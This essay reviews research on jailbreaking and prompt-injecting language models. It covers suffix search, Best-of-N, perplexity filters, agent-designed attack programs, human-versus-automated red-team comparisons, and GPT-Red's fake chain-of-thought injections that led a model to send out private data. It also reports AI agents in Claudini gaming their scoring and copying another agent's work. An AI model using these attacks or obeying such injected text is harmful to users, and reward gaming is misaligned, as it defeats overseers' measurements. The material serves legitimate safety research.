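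Andriushchenko and colleagues used random search and several other techniques to get harmful answers to all 50 of their test requests from every leading model they attacked, including GPT-4o and Llama-3-8B. They used GPT-4 to judge the answers and found several false positives for one model, Claude 2.1.

Much of this success came from a prompt template that the researchers wrote by hand and adapted to some of the models. The template surrounded the request with rules for how to answer. On GPT-3.5, it worked for all 50 requests without any search. For harder targets, the researchers added the random search, often starting from a suffix that had already worked on an easier request. The experiment is therefore better evidence for combining handwritten prompts with search than for search alone. *Jailbreaking LLMs Without Gradients or Priors* describes a newer random search that needs no handwritten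 template but still uses the output probabilities.

*FlipJev* (2026) describes a black-box search against Jev, a model that answers set questions about documents. The search found suffixes that changed Jev's answer on 122 of 264 documents not used in the search. When the researchers added an instruction to guard the boundary between the document and the task, the same suffixes changed 155 answers. This suggests that the suffixes work because particular words push the answer towards "no", whatever they ask for, rather than because the model reads them as orders. A person trying to persuade the model is unlikely to find such words.

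### Repeating a request with small changes

The simplest automatic search doesn't use the results of earlier attempts to choose the next one. In *Best-of-N Jailbreaking*, Hughes, Price and colleagues (2024) randomly altered how an ordinary harmful request was written, for example by scrambling letters within words, switching capitals or replacing characters. They sent altered versions until one got a harmful reply or they reached a limit of *N* attempts. The altered requests look odd but are still readable.

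"Best-of-N Jailbreaking" tested 159 requests by trying altered versions of each until one succeeded. When Claude 3.5 Sonnet was asked each question once, in plain form, 0.6% of the requests succeeded. With up to 100 altered versions per request, 41% succeeded at least once. With up to 10,000, 78% did, compared with 89% for GPT-4o. The method also works on other kinds of input, such as pictures of text with varied fonts and colours, or recordings with changes in speed and background noise.

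Part of the effect comes from repetition alone. But depending on the model, the altered versions succeeded on 3.5 to 22 times as many requests as the unaltered text did when the researchers sent it 500 times. An altered version that had worked once produced a harmful reply again only about 20% of the time, so many of the successes depended on chance as well as spelling.

Hughes and colleagues found that the share of requests broken, *R*, roughly followed a power law:

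−log *R* = *a* × *N*⁻ᵇ

Here *a* and *b* are constants that depend on the model. For Claude 3.5 Sonnet, −log *R* falls from 0.89 at 100 attempts to 0.25 at 10,000, so it nearly halves with every tenfold increase in attempts. If the curve were exact, 1,000 attempts would break about 62% of the requests and 100,000 would break about 88%. When Hughes and colleagues used the first 1,000 attempts to predict the text results at 10,000, their predictions were off by 4.4 percentage points on average.

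Such a curve can arise because some requests are much harder than others. For example, if three requests have chances of success per attempt of 1 in 10, 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100,000, the average chance of breaking a request is 37% after 100 attempts, 55% after 1,000, 70% after 10,000 and 88% after 100,000. The easiest request almost always succeeds within the first 100 attempts, and later growth comes from the harder ones. The average would also rise smoothly if there were a fourth request that could never succeed, so the curve is weak support for Hughes and colleagues' suggestion that the method may eventually break any request.

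Later work has questioned the shape of the curve. *Escaping Alignment* (2026) finds that the success rate does not follow a clean power law, and that an apparent speed-up at large *N* may come from the limited number of requests in the data. *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?* (2025) points out that Hughes and colleagues stopped attacking a request after its first success. It suggests that this may be why two ways of estimating the curve's slope disagreed more for their data than for data with a fixed number of attempts.

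With so many attempts, the measured success rate also depends heavily on the scoring. A judge that wrongly accepts one reply in 1,000 would report a success for nearly every request after 10,000 attempts. *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (2026) reports that repeating unchanged requests succeeded for 100% of them when any reply without refusal phrases counted as a success, 50% when a language model evaluated the answers, and 42% in an informal manual review. Hughes and colleagues checked every apparent success by hand, but they also counted incomplete answers that contained relevant information.

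Best-of-N is better evidence that manual red-teaming takes too much expert time than that it misses prompts people wouldn't think of. Anyone can think of typing a request in odd capitals, and people in contests have used stranger disguises, but they lack the patience to do it thousands of times. A run with up to 100 attempts per request cost $9 on GPT-4o and succeeded on half the requests. At one attempt a minute, the same run could take up to 265 hours by hand. The $9 does not include the researchers' time for checking the replies.

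Skilled prompt writing also reduces the number of attempts needed. When Hughes and colleagues combined Best-of-N with a long prompt containing many examples, they succeeded on 74% of the requests to Claude 3.5 Sonnet with 274 attempts instead of about 6,000.

### AI agents that design the search

People designed all these search methods. In *Claudini* (2026), AI agents took over much of that work. The researchers gave an agent, usually Claude Opus 4.6, the code and results of 33 earlier methods, along with a script that scored new ones using a fixed amount of computing. The agent read the results, wrote a new search method, ran it, checked the score and started again. The agent wrote only the search programs, which then generated the attack prompts.

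In the main experiment, each method had to find a suffix that made a model produce ten tokens chosen at random. The task is harmless, and because random tokens have no meaning to exploit, a good score mostly reflects good searching. For comparison, the researchers used a standard tuning program to try 100 combinations of settings for each of the 25 best earlier methods.

The agent beat the best tuned method by its sixth experiment. After about 80 experiments, its best method averaged a loss of 0.26 on new targets, compared with 2.45 for the best tuned method. Another agent, based on the Chinese model Kimi K2.6, did about as well.

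The new methods also worked on a task they were not designed for. Meta-SecAlign-70B is a model trained to resist prompt injections. In 50 scenarios, the researchers tried to make it output the word "Hacked" instead of answering the user. The best agent-designed method succeeded in all 50, while the best tuned earlier method succeeded in 82%. Agent-designed methods also outperformed earlier ones against a model built to screen prompts.

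The agents depended heavily on earlier human work. When Opus 4.6 began with only GCG and internet access, its best loss on the practice targets was 2.12, compared with 0.12 when it had all 33 methods. For GPT-5.5, the figures were 6.03 and 1.06. Most of the new methods combined parts of published ones, and most versions differed from earlier ones only in their settings. The few new ideas were mainly ways to help the search when it stopped improving, such as replacing some tokens at random.

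*Claudini* presents this as a lower limit on what agents can do. It suggests that its set-up discouraged new ideas because the agent had to run a complete attack to test each one. That may be right, but the experiment doesn't test it. The experiment does show that an agent can do in about 100 experiments a kind of tuning and recombination that would otherwise take experts' time.

People also had to watch the agents. Once Claude had run out of real improvements, it began to exploit the scoring, for instance by making the suffix longer than the rules allowed. This lowered the loss on the practice target but did not help on new ones. Within eight attempts, GPT-5.5 found that it could start the search with the target text already in the prompt, and the researchers told it to stop. In another run, the GPT-5.5 agent looked at a Claude agent's solutions on the same computers and tried to build on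 them, so the researchers restarted it from an earlier point.

All the methods in *Claudini* need white-box access. *AUTORISE* (Gautam, Bahramali and Atluri, 2026) applied a similar loop to black-box attacks with readable prompts. A coding agent repeatedly rewrote a program that generates jailbreak prompts, starting from nine known techniques. In a test against GPT-4.1, an average of 46% of attempts succeeded during the last 13 of 30 rounds when the agent could change only numerical settings, 64% when it could also add new prompt templates, and 79% when it could rewrite the whole program.

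When given full freedom, the agent combined techniques to write prompts that imitated documents such as sworn testimony and purchasing requests. A person could have written these prompts, but the agent was faster. It produced two sets of 200 prompts in about 15 hours for $116, or 29 cents per prompt.

That price excludes the work of setting up the scoring. Three language models judged whether each attack had succeeded, and Gautam and colleagues compared their verdicts with 1,100 examples that people had labelled. With the first set of instructions, only about two thirds of the judges' "harmful" verdicts matched the human labels. With rewritten instructions, the share rose to 91%.

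## How unnatural prompts compare with handwritten ones

Prompts found by automatic search support the coverage claim only if they work where handwritten ones fail. In *An Interpretable N-gram Perplexity Threat Model for Large Language Model Jailbreaks*, Boreiko, Panfilov and colleagues (2024) write that manual red-teaming misses many unnatural but very successful attacks. They cite two papers on automated attacks, but neither measured what a manual red team could find on the same models.

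A good test would give skilled people and a search program the same models, requests and time. Two simpler early experiments ran ready-made handwritten prompts and optimised suffixes on the same models and requests.

### Suffixes against ready-made handwritten prompts

In their 2023 work on GCG, Zou and colleagues sent 388 harmful requests to five commercial models. They sent each request alone, then with a handwritten instruction to begin the reply with "Sure, here's", and with suffixes that GCG had optimised on small open models. The table shows the share of requests that got a harmful answer. In the last column, a request counts as successful if at least one of four suffixes got a harmful answer.

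| Model | Request alone | "Sure, here's" | One suffix | Any of four suffixes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 1.8% | 5.7% | 47.4% | 86.6% |
| GPT-4 | 8.0% | 13.1% | 29.1% | 46.9% |
| Claude 1 | 0% | 0% | 37.6% | 47.9% |
| Claude 2 | 0% | 0% | 1.8% | 2.1% |
| PaLM 2 | 0% | 0% | 36.1% | 66.0% |

The suffixes did better than the handwritten attack on all five models, though only slightly on Claude 2. But the handwritten attack was a single short phrase, and any competent tester would go on to try others.

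*HarmBench* (Mazeika, Phan and colleagues, 2024) used better handwritten prompts. It inserted each harmful request into a fixed set of jailbreak templates that users had shared online, similar to the "Do Anything Now" prompts that ask a model to play a character without rules. It also tested many automated attacks, including tree of attacks with pruning (TAP), in which a language model writes several readable versions of a prompt, develops the promising ones and drops the rest.

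The next table gives Mazeika and colleagues' results for 200 self-contained requests, as the share of prompts that got a harmful reply. For the open models, GCG optimised a new suffix for each request on the model itself. For the commercial models, the researchers used suffixes optimised on four open models.

| Model | Plain request | Handwritten templates | Optimised suffixes | TAP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
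| Llama 2 7B Chat (open) | 0% | 0.1% | 34.5% | 5.5% |
| Vicuna 13B (open) | 13.5% | 46.9% | 87.0% | 71.4% |
| Zephyr 7B (open) | 83.0% | 83.4% | 90.5% | 83.0% |
| Zephyr 7B trained against GCG (open) | 1.0% | 5.2% | 0% | 76.5% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo, June 2023 | 16.5% | 25.9% | 45.6% | 52.3% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo, November 2023 | 35.0% | 2.7% | 55.8% | 46.7% |
| GPT-4, June 2023 | 10.0% | 3.9% | 14.0% | 43.7% |
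| Claude 2 | 0% | 0% | 1.2% | 2.0% |
| Gemini Pro | 11.5% | 11.1% | 15.6% | 39.0% |

All these models are several generations old, so the rates don't describe current models. At the time, suffixes beat the templates on every commercial model tested, but the comparison favours the suffixes. GCG took about 20 minutes of computing on each request for a small model, while the templates were the same for every request and model. The templates' rate is also an average over the whole set, so a person who tried them all and kept the best one would have succeeded on more requests.

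Published templates can become much less effective within months. On GPT-3.5 Turbo, their success rate fell from 25.9% with the June 2023 version to 2.7% with the November version, far below the 35% for plain requests. OpenAI had probably trained the newer version to recognise such templates, so that using one made a refusal more likely. The suffixes' success rate, however, rose from 45.6% to 55.8% between the two versions.

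Meta trained Llama 2 through several rounds of manual red-teaming, so the model is a partial test of whether training against handwritten attacks also protects against unnatural ones. The templates almost never worked on it, but GCG succeeded on 34.5% of requests. That rate is much lower than on Vicuna but still shows a large gap in Llama 2's protection. Other differences in training may explain part of the contrast.

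Mazeika and colleagues also tried the reverse. They trained a version of Zephyr to refuse requests with suffixes that GCG kept updating during the training. GCG then failed on all 200 requests, and handwritten templates succeeded only 5.2% of the time, compared with 83.4% for the standard Zephyr. But TAP still succeeded on 76.5%. The training protected the model against fixed, readable templates it had never seen, but hardly at all against readable prompts that a program adapted to it. At least for this model, an attack's ability to adapt mattered more than its readability.

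### Filters for improbable text

Gibberish looks nothing like ordinary text, so a filter can detect it. The usual measure is perplexity, which is high when the tokens are improbable. To calculate it, Boreiko and colleagues counted pairs of neighbouring tokens in a trillion tokens of web pages, books, code and other text. The probability *p* of a token is the number of times the pair occurs divided by the number of times its first token occurs. Eight tokens in a row contain seven pairs, so their perplexity is

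(1/*p*₁ × 1/*p*₂ × … × 1/*p*₇)^(1/7)

Their filter blocks a prompt if any eight tokens in a row have a perplexity above 38,276. They chose this limit so that 99.9% of ordinary text would pass.

If every pair has a probability of one in a million, the perplexity is a million and the filter blocks the prompt. But if only three pairs are that rare and the other four have a probability of one in a thousand, the perplexity is about 19,300 and the prompt passes. An attacker can therefore use some very strange pairs if the prompt also contains enough common ones.

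The filter stopped nearly all suffixes from GCG and from the random search that Andriushchenko and colleagues developed. Boreiko and colleagues then changed both programs to accept only replacements that passed the filter. They tested 300 harmful requests on ten open models with up to 13 billion parameters. GCG's average success rate per request was 28% without a filter, and the adapted version's was 24% with the filter. For random search, the rates were 89% and 82%. Three automated methods designed to write more fluent text averaged between 10% and 19% with the filter.

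The 82% result combines handwritten and unnatural text, because random search puts a handwritten template around its suffix. GCG, which uses no template, beat the best fluent method by only 24% to 19%. On Llama 3.1 8B, GCG with the filter succeeded on 7% of requests and random search on 96%. The template probably accounts for much of that difference, though the search methods also differ.

With a stricter filter that lets only 95% of ordinary text pass, random search rarely had a success rate above 25% on Llama 2 7B, compared with about 62% under the looser filter. But a commercial chatbot could hardly reject so many harmless prompts. Even the looser filter causes problems for people who don't write in English, because Boreiko and colleagues based it on word counts from mostly English text. It blocked 0.3% of the test requests in English, 29% when they were translated into German and 69%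 in Finnish.

The filter adds little work for an attacker who knows about it. Adapting random search to the filter raised the typical amount of computing per attack on Llama 2 7B by about half. The resulting suffixes consist of fairly common pairs of tokens but make no sense as a whole, so a person would be unlikely to write them. The coverage claim therefore mostly holds even with a filter of this kind.

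### Transfer to other models

An attack optimised on one model may not work on another. Meade, Patel and Reddy (2024), in *Universal Adversarial Triggers Are Not Universal*, repeated three of Zou and colleagues' set-ups and tried the suffixes on 13 open models. They measured how much a suffix raised the share of 25 requests that got a harmful reply, as judged by a language model.

The suffixes worked on some models, but the average increase was zero on Llama 2 7B, Gemma 7B and one version of Starling 7B. Suffixes optimised on either Llama 2 7B or Llama 2 13B did not work on the other. Even suffixes optimised on Llama 2 13B raised its rate by only 4 percentage points on average.

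GCG succeeded much more often on the same model in HarmBench, where it worked for 28% of the 200 requests. The main reason is probably that Mazeika and colleagues optimised a separate suffix for each request, while Meade and colleagues looked for a single suffix that would work on all 25 of theirs.

The resistant models had all been trained on comparisons between better and worse replies. Other models had been trained only to imitate examples of good replies, including refusals, and GCG broke these quickly. Meade and colleagues made one of them by training the base version of Llama 2 7B on replies from its chat version. It answered 0.2% of plain harmful requests, while Starling, which was more resistant to GCG, answered 1.0%. A tester who sent only plain requests would have judged this model at least as safe as Starling. Handwritten jailbreaks might have revealed the difference, but Meade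 and colleagues did not try any.

Suffixes sometimes transfer to commercial models. Meade and colleagues reproduced the transfer to GPT-3.5 but found little transfer to GPT-4. In HarmBench, borrowed suffixes raised the success rate over plain requests by 21 percentage points on the November version of GPT-3.5 Turbo, but by only 4 on GPT-4. Zou and colleagues suggest that their suffixes worked well on GPT-3.5 because they had optimised them on Vicuna, which was trained on ChatGPT's replies. If so, the attacker needs to optimise suffixes on a model that resembles the target.

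A longer search does not necessarily produce a suffix that transfers better. In one of Zou and colleagues' runs, transfer to commercial models improved during the first half of the search and then got worse, although the loss on the open models kept falling. The program was apparently fitting the suffix to quirks of the open models that the commercial models did not share.

*Investigating Adversarial Trigger Transfer in Large Language Models* (2025), the journal version of the paper by Meade and colleagues, has a more cautious title. The caution seems right, since the experiments show that transfer is unreliable, but an attacker who can try several suffixes needs only one that works.

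### Attackers without white-box access

Outsiders cannot access the weights of models such as Claude or GPT, so they cannot run GCG on them directly. They can run it on open models and try the resulting prompts on the closed ones, with the mixed results described above, or use a search method that does not need gradients. The objection does not apply to open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download.

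Whether suffixes transfer between models also matters less for a developer's own tests, because the developer has white-box access to its model and can optimise suffixes on it directly. If the search finds a suffix that works, the model has a fault that manual testing would probably have missed. How urgent the repair is depends on whether outsiders could find that suffix or a similar one.

### Why unnatural prompts work

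One explanation is that safety training covers fewer kinds of input than a model's general training, which includes code, lists and badly formatted web pages. Zou and colleagues point out that developers mainly train models to resist handwritten attacks, and they suspect that this leaves models open to automated ones. The results for Llama 2 fit this explanation, since its developers had trained it against handwritten attacks and GCG still succeeded on a third of the requests.

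Researchers have also looked for the cause inside models. *Universal Jailbreak Suffixes Are Strong Attention Hijackers* reports experiments with about 1,200 GCG suffixes, each optimised for one request to the small model Gemma 2 2B. Across 741 requests, most suffixes worked on more than 2%, and the best worked on 20% to 60%.

The researchers then tested which connections inside the model the attacks needed. A chatbot's input ends with a few standard tokens that mark where the reply should begin. When the researchers stopped these tokens from using information from the suffix, nearly all the attacks failed. At this point in the input, a GCG suffix influenced the model more than 1.5 times as strongly as other kinds of added text, including a handwritten jailbreak that ordered the model to cooperate.

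The researchers also tested whether a suffix does more than make the model begin with "Sure". They supplied a compliant opening themselves and blocked the same connection again. For most suffixes, more than 60% of the attacks that had worked with the supplied opening then failed, so the suffix must also have affected the rest of the reply.

The researchers also used this finding to defend against the attacks. Weakening the suffix's influence at this point at least halved the attacks' success rate while barely reducing the quality of ordinary replies. They tested only small open models and one style of handwritten jailbreak, so other handwritten prompts might have as strong an effect as the suffix.

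Some unnatural prompts may instead be substitutes for text a person could write. *Why do universal adversarial attacks work on large language models?* (2023) proposes that the model treats a nonsense string as if it were meaningful. In GPT-2, an older model, strings optimised to produce racist text had internal representations close to those of real racist sentences. A suffix can also contain part of a recognisable instruction. One that Zou and colleagues found includes "please reiterate the first sentence by putting Sure", which is close to the handwritten instruction they used for comparison.

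If this hypothesis holds for modern models, some unnatural prompts exploit weaknesses that people could also exploit in plain language. Manual red-teaming would then miss a smaller share of weaknesses than of prompts. But the plain version may not work as well. On GPT-3.5, the handwritten instruction got harmful answers to 5.7% of requests, compared with 47.4% for a single suffix.

### Claude models in 2026

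For the Italian Institute of Artificial Intelligence, Franco (2026), in *Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models*, tested three of Anthropic's models: Claude Opus 4.8, Fable 5 and its successor Fable 5.1. The study used 7,826 harmful requests of 55 kinds and four types of automated attack:

- Six fixed disguises, which included codes and ciphers but also readable frames such as "Do Anything Now" role-play and requests for an encyclopedia article.
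- Persuasion, in which a language model rewrites the request once, for example by claiming authority or describing a hypothetical case.
- Iterative rewriting, in which a language model reads each refusal and tries again.
- TAP, the tree search that Mazeika and colleagues had used.

An attempt counted as a success only if at least four of five language models from different companies classified the reply as harmful. The table shows the share of attempts that succeeded, counting one full run of TAP or iterative rewriting as one attempt.

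| Attack | Opus 4.8 | Fable 5 | Fable 5.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed disguises | 0.17% | 0.04% | – |
| Persuasion | 3.0% | 0.4% | 7.6% |
| Iterative rewriting (only some kinds of request) | 7.7% | 4.7% | – |
| TAP | 8.5% | 5.0% | 8.8% |

The fixed disguises had six attempts per request, but their success rates per request are still very low. Their 80 successes on Opus 4.8 broke at most 80 of the 7,826 requests, or 1%. Franco concludes that disguising a request is no longer a viable attack on these models and that the remaining weakness is in how a request is framed.

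That conclusion holds for fixed disguises but provides little evidence about optimised suffixes, which the study did not include. Codes and role-play templates are the same for every model, like the handwritten templates in HarmBench, whereas GCG adapts its suffix to a model. Suffix search on open models is still improving, as the agent-designed methods in *Claudini* show. How well current suffixes would work on the Fable models is unknown.

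Fable 5's low rates also exaggerate its strength. It gave no reply to 44% of attempts with persuasion and TAP, compared with 9% for Opus 4.8. When it replied, TAP succeeded about as often as on Opus 4.8 (9.7% against 10.1%). The increase from Fable 5 to Fable 5.1 is uncertain too, because Franco used a newer attacker model for Fable 5.1.

A person could have written many of the prompts that worked. On Fable 5.1, successful frames included a researcher studying coercion, a compliance team modelling fraud and a novelist writing a violent scene. Contestants in the indirect prompt injection arena often used similar pretexts. In a 2025 comparison with human attackers, an automated search produced no clearly new strategy. For such prompts, the difficulty is finding out which familiar frame works for which request on which model.

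Each model was weakest in a different category. When Franco pooled the results for persuasion and TAP, Fable 5.1 was weakest on psychological manipulation, where 45.6% of attempts succeeded. Opus 4.8 was weakest on phishing and ransomware, at 26.7%, while no such attempts succeeded on Fable 5.1. Fable 5 was weakest on misinformation, at 21.7%. A red team that concentrated on cyberattacks would have found Opus 4.8's worst weakness but missed those of both Fable models.

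If writing one persuasive prompt and judging the reply took five minutes, testing all 7,826 requests by hand would take about 650 hours per model. But a team could find the worst weaknesses with a much smaller sample. Twenty requests of each of the 55 kinds would take about 92 hours, and if attempts of one kind succeeded 20% of the time, the team would have a 99% chance of at least one success among its twenty. At a 1% success rate, the chance would be only 18%. For readable attacks, the main practical gaps in manual testing are therefore rare failures and new versions that nobody has had time to retest.

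## Direct comparisons of people and automated attackers

An automated attacker can retest every new version of a model overnight, but it can replace manual red-teaming only if it also finds the faults that people would find. Several studies since 2022 have compared the two directly. People did better in some and automated attackers in others, largely because the studies gave the two sides different conditions and measured success differently.

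### Human questions against machine-written ones

The first comparison used existing human questions. Perez and colleagues tested a chatbot built on Gopher, a DeepMind language model, and counted its offensive replies. Gopher also wrote test questions. The researchers gave it the start of a list of questions to ask someone and let it continue until it had produced 500,000 different ones. The chatbot replied offensively to 18,444 of them (3.7%).

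For comparison, the researchers took 2,598 opening questions that paid people had written for an earlier dataset of attempts to provoke chatbots. They then used reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for success, to train Gopher to write more provocative questions. One version's questions were about as effective and varied as the human ones. Another version got offensive replies more than 40% of the time, but 78% of its questions contained the word "invisible", as in "If you were invisible, what would you do?" It repeated one trick, much as some of Anthropic's crowdworkers did.

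The people in this comparison had never attacked this chatbot, and only their opening questions counted, so they could not react to its replies. The classifier that judged the replies was also trained on the same human dataset, which may have made it better at recognising the kinds of offence that people had provoked. Still, about 36% of the human questions were themselves offensive, compared with 2.3% of those from untrained Gopher and at most 19% of those from the trained versions. Perez and colleagues concluded that human and automated attacks target different faults.

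*Curiosity-driven Red-teaming for Large Language Models* (2024) reports a small trial in which people got no replies that a classifier rated more than 50% likely to be toxic, while the automated attacker got many. But one of the attacker's questions was how to find out whether a cat is a good friend. A small Llama 2 model replied that cats are not sentient and cannot be friends, and the classifier rated this reply 98.7% likely to be toxic. A person looking for harmful replies would not have counted it as a success, so the automated attacker's lead is partly due to scoring errors.

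### Half an hour of conversation against a single prompt

In *LLM Defenses Are Not Robust to Multi-Turn Human Jailbreaks Yet* (2024), Li, Han and colleagues hired experienced red-teamers to attack four defended versions of Llama 3 8B, a small open model. Most of the red-teamers had already tested several leading models before those models were released. For each of 240 harmful requests from HarmBench, a red-teamer had up to 30 minutes to get an answer in conversation. If the attempt succeeded only partly, a second person started from scratch, and a third could try if a reviewer rejected the result.

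The researchers also ran six automated attacks, including GCG, on three of the defended models. The table shows the share of requests on which the human and automated attackers each succeeded. The automated attackers succeeded on a request if at least one of the six attacks worked. For Cygnet, a commercial system, the automated result comes from its developers' own tests.

| Defence | People | Automated attacks | People's average time per success |
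|---|---|---|---|
| RR | 51.7% | 8.3% | 13.9 minutes |
| LAT | 75.4% | 10.0% | 17.3 minutes |
| DERTA | 87.9% | 68.3% | 12.6 minutes |
| Cygnet | 70.4% | 0% | 16.5 minutes |

People succeeded far more often than the automated attacks, but they could send as many messages as they liked, while every automated attack had to work in a single prompt. About 92% of the successful human conversations took more than one turn. If that share was the same for every defence, people's first messages succeeded on only about 4% of the requests to RR, 6% to LAT and 7% to DERTA. The automated attacks did better on all three. These estimates are unfair to the people, who had no reason to put everything into one message, but they suggest that much of the human lead came from being able to send several messages.

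The red-teamers also learned how each defence behaved. RR produced gibberish whenever certain words came up, so they gave the forbidden things new names. A ploy they called "Opposite Day" worked well on DERTA and Cygnet but hardly at all on LAT, where one red-teamer had more success asking for a "trolling" tone. The automated attacks used their default settings and were not adjusted to each defence.

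The average times in the table cover only successful attempts. If every failed attempt on RR used the full 30 minutes, the first round took about 87 hours for 124 successes, or 42 minutes per success. That is three times the average in the table, before counting second attempts and reviews. Li and colleagues describe human red-teaming as orders of magnitude more expensive than the automated attacks, and warn against reading their results as a one-to-one comparison.

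The researchers also tried to remove knowledge of dangerous biology from Llama 3 8B, then had the red-teamers try to recover it. The red-teamers had no technical background in biosecurity and struggled to finish within 30 minutes, so the researchers removed the limit and stopped after 240 hours in total, an average of more than five hours for each of the 43 questions. The red-teamers still succeeded on a share of the questions 25.6 percentage points higher than the six automated attacks combined.

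### When attackers choose whether to automate

Automated attacks outperformed manual ones on Crucible, a public website where people practise attacking AI systems. In *The Automation Advantage in AI Red Teaming*, Mulla, Dawson and colleagues (2025) analysed 214,271 attempts by 1,674 users on 30 challenges. In a typical challenge, the user had to make a language model reveal a secret string, either by typing prompts into a chat window or by writing a program to send them.

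Mulla and colleagues counted each combination of a user and a challenge as one case. Users solved 69.5% of the 347 cases in which they automated at least some of the work, and 47.6% of the others. Among the automated cases, users who relied only on programs solved 76.9%, and those who also typed prompts by hand solved 63.1%.

Users chose whether to automate, so the two groups may have differed in other ways. However, the gap in success rates is not explained by people automating their attacks on easier challenges. Based on the published figures, if automating users had succeeded at the manual rate on each challenge they tried, they would have solved about 48% of their cases, almost exactly the overall manual rate.

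Differences in skill and persistence might explain the gap in success rates between manual and automated attacks. Someone who typed three prompts and lost interest counts as a manual failure, while someone who wrote a program is unlikely to give up so soon. Half of the users made 18 attempts or fewer across all challenges, and 41% never solved one. The researchers also had to infer who was automating from the timing, number and content of the prompts. They initially labelled sessions with ten or fewer attempts as manual, which puts most of the people who gave up quickly in the manual group.

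Successful manual attacks took a median of 1.5 minutes, compared with 11.6 minutes for automated ones. Mulla and colleagues point out that this comparison is biased. People had little reason to write a program for a challenge they had just solved by hand, so the easiest successes were nearly always manual.

Manual attackers also needed fewer attempts per solved case. Mulla and colleagues report an average of eight attempts per manual session, which comes to about 152,000 attempts for roughly 3,000 solved cases, or about 50 each. The remaining 62,000 or so attempts went into about 240 cases solved with automation, or about 260 each. These estimates are rough because some users switched between the two methods. The published average of 472.5 attempts per automated session can't be right, as it would imply more attempts than the whole dataset contains.

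Two successful attacks illustrate the difference between automated and human attackers. In one challenge, a chatbot guarded a database table called "concessions". A program sent hundreds of variations on database commands, and on the 614th, which asked for "confessions", the chatbot printed the table's contents while saying it was not allowed to. A person could have thought of the misspelling but would probably have given up long before the 614th attempt. In another challenge, a person got the secret on the twelfth attempt by asking for a riddle about it and requesting only the answer.

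### A contest and a search on the same scenarios

In October 2025 Nasr and colleagues published a comparison of people and an automated attacker on the same scenarios. Their main aim was to test 12 published defences against jailbreaks and prompt injections. For most of these defences, the reported attack success rates were near zero against fixed sets of attacks, but attackers who adapted to the defence succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the 12.

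To collect human attacks, the researchers ran an online contest with more than 500 participants and $20,000 in prizes. Participants wrote and submitted prompt injections, then watched the AI agent's reasoning and actions. Shorter successful attacks scored more points, so people had a reason to keep working on an attack after it succeeded.

The automated attacker was a search program that kept a collection of attack texts. In each round, Gemini 2.5 Pro read some earlier attempts and their results, then wrote new versions. The program tried these on the target, and another language model rated each result from 1 to 10 to show which failed attempts had come close. The program then stored the best attacks, keeping texts of different lengths and styles so that the collection would not fill up with one approach.

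The contest and the search had 29 scenarios in common. People collectively broke all 29, while the search broke 20 (69%) with up to 800 queries per scenario.

The difference was much smaller for individuals. Only three participants tried all 29 scenarios. The best broke 75%, about two scenarios more than the search, and the other two did worse than the search. People spent more effort on some scenarios than others, so even these results are uncertain.

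The main weakness of the comparison is that the search ran only once per scenario, while up to several hundred people made independent attempts. Results varied a lot between runs of the search, and most runs stopped improving after 100 to 200 queries, so starting again would probably have helped more than continuing. If, for illustration, a fresh run had a 20% chance of breaking each of the nine remaining scenarios, ten more runs on each would break about eight of them on average. Nasr and colleagues also expect that several independent runs would have done much better.

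The search's performance also depended heavily on the target. In a larger set of 80 scenarios, it succeeded in all of those run against an undefended Gemini 2.5 Pro, but in only 47% of those run against GPT-5 Mini with a defence called Spotlighting. Against the undefended Gemini model, it needed a median of just 13 queries to find a working attack.

The search tried ciphers, foreign languages, poems, computer code and fake system messages. Nasr and colleagues noticed no completely new strategy, though they call this an impression from a quick look. Many successful attacks used an ordinary pretext, such as telling an assistant that it had to email someone before it could show a list of participants. People in earlier contests had used the same idea. On this evidence, an automated attacker that writes readable text can save a lot of work, but it doesn't find types of attack that people would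 overlook.

### GPT-Red

OpenAI's GPT-Red, announced in July 2026, found a new type of attack. It is a version of GPT-5.5 that OpenAI trained specifically to attack other models. The training used about as much computing power as the later training stages of a recent GPT-5 model, and OpenAI describes it as the largest documented safety training run.

GPT-Red trains through self-play, in which it and a group of defending models improve by practising against each other. In each round, a defender gets an ordinary task, such as searching the web. The training program chooses a place where outside text enters the task, such as a search result, and gives GPT-Red a goal, such as making the defender send a password to a web address. GPT-Red writes an attack, tries it on the defender and uses the result to revise it. Automatic checks reject the final version if it changes anything a real attacker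 could not control. GPT-Red earns a reward if the attack works, and the defender earns one for resisting it and finishing the task.

When OpenAI trained the attacker against only one defender, the attacker often settled on a few tricks that worked against that defender. Training against many defenders with different weaknesses forced the attacker to probe each one. In a test with nine defenders, an early version of the attacker found attacks that worked on one defender but often failed on others.

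#### The arena result

OpenAI tested GPT-Red on a copy of the indirect prompt injection arena from late 2025, with GPT-5.1 as the target. According to OpenAI's announcement, GPT-Red succeeded in 84% of scenarios and people in 13%. The scenarios differed from those in GPT-Red's training.

The announcement does not give the number of attempts or hours for either side. It also does not explain why several hundred people broke only 13% of the scenarios in thousands of attempts. In the original contest, people broke 35% of the scenarios even on Claude Opus 4.5, the model with the lowest attack success rate per attempt.

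OpenAI's technical paper compares average success rates, using attacks that people had already written for the contest as the human side. The 13% is therefore probably the success rate of a typical human attack, not the share of scenarios that at least one person broke. GPT-Red's attacks had been tested repeatedly on the target before they counted.

OpenAI ran the same test on GPT-5.5, which had not had the special training. It did about as well as people when it had to write an attack without trying it on the target first, and much better when it could query the target. GPT-Red did better still. Access to the target therefore accounts for part of the difference between GPT-Red and people. In training, GPT-Red could often also see the probabilities that a defender assigned to its tokens, which contestants normally cannot see.

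GPT-Red's special training helps most with difficult targets. In a separate test, GPT-Red and ordinary GPT-5.5 each tried to make a coding agent leak data in ten scenarios. They did about equally well on the easy scenarios, but GPT-5.5 then stopped making progress while GPT-Red continued to find attacks.

#### Fake chain-of-thought

Many language models write out their reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they answer. GPT-Red learned to write attacks that imitate this reasoning. In one example, a search result contained plausible information followed by what looked like the model's own notes. The notes cited a nonexistent policy and concluded that the model should run a command that would send private data to the attacker. The model treated the notes as its own earlier reasoning and ran the command.

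According to OpenAI, the success rate of these attacks reached 95% or more on GPT-5.1 but was below 10% on GPT-5.6 Sol, which had trained against GPT-Red. The attacks appeared only late in training. GPT-Red began with simple orders to ignore earlier instructions and moved on to more elaborate attacks as the defenders improved.

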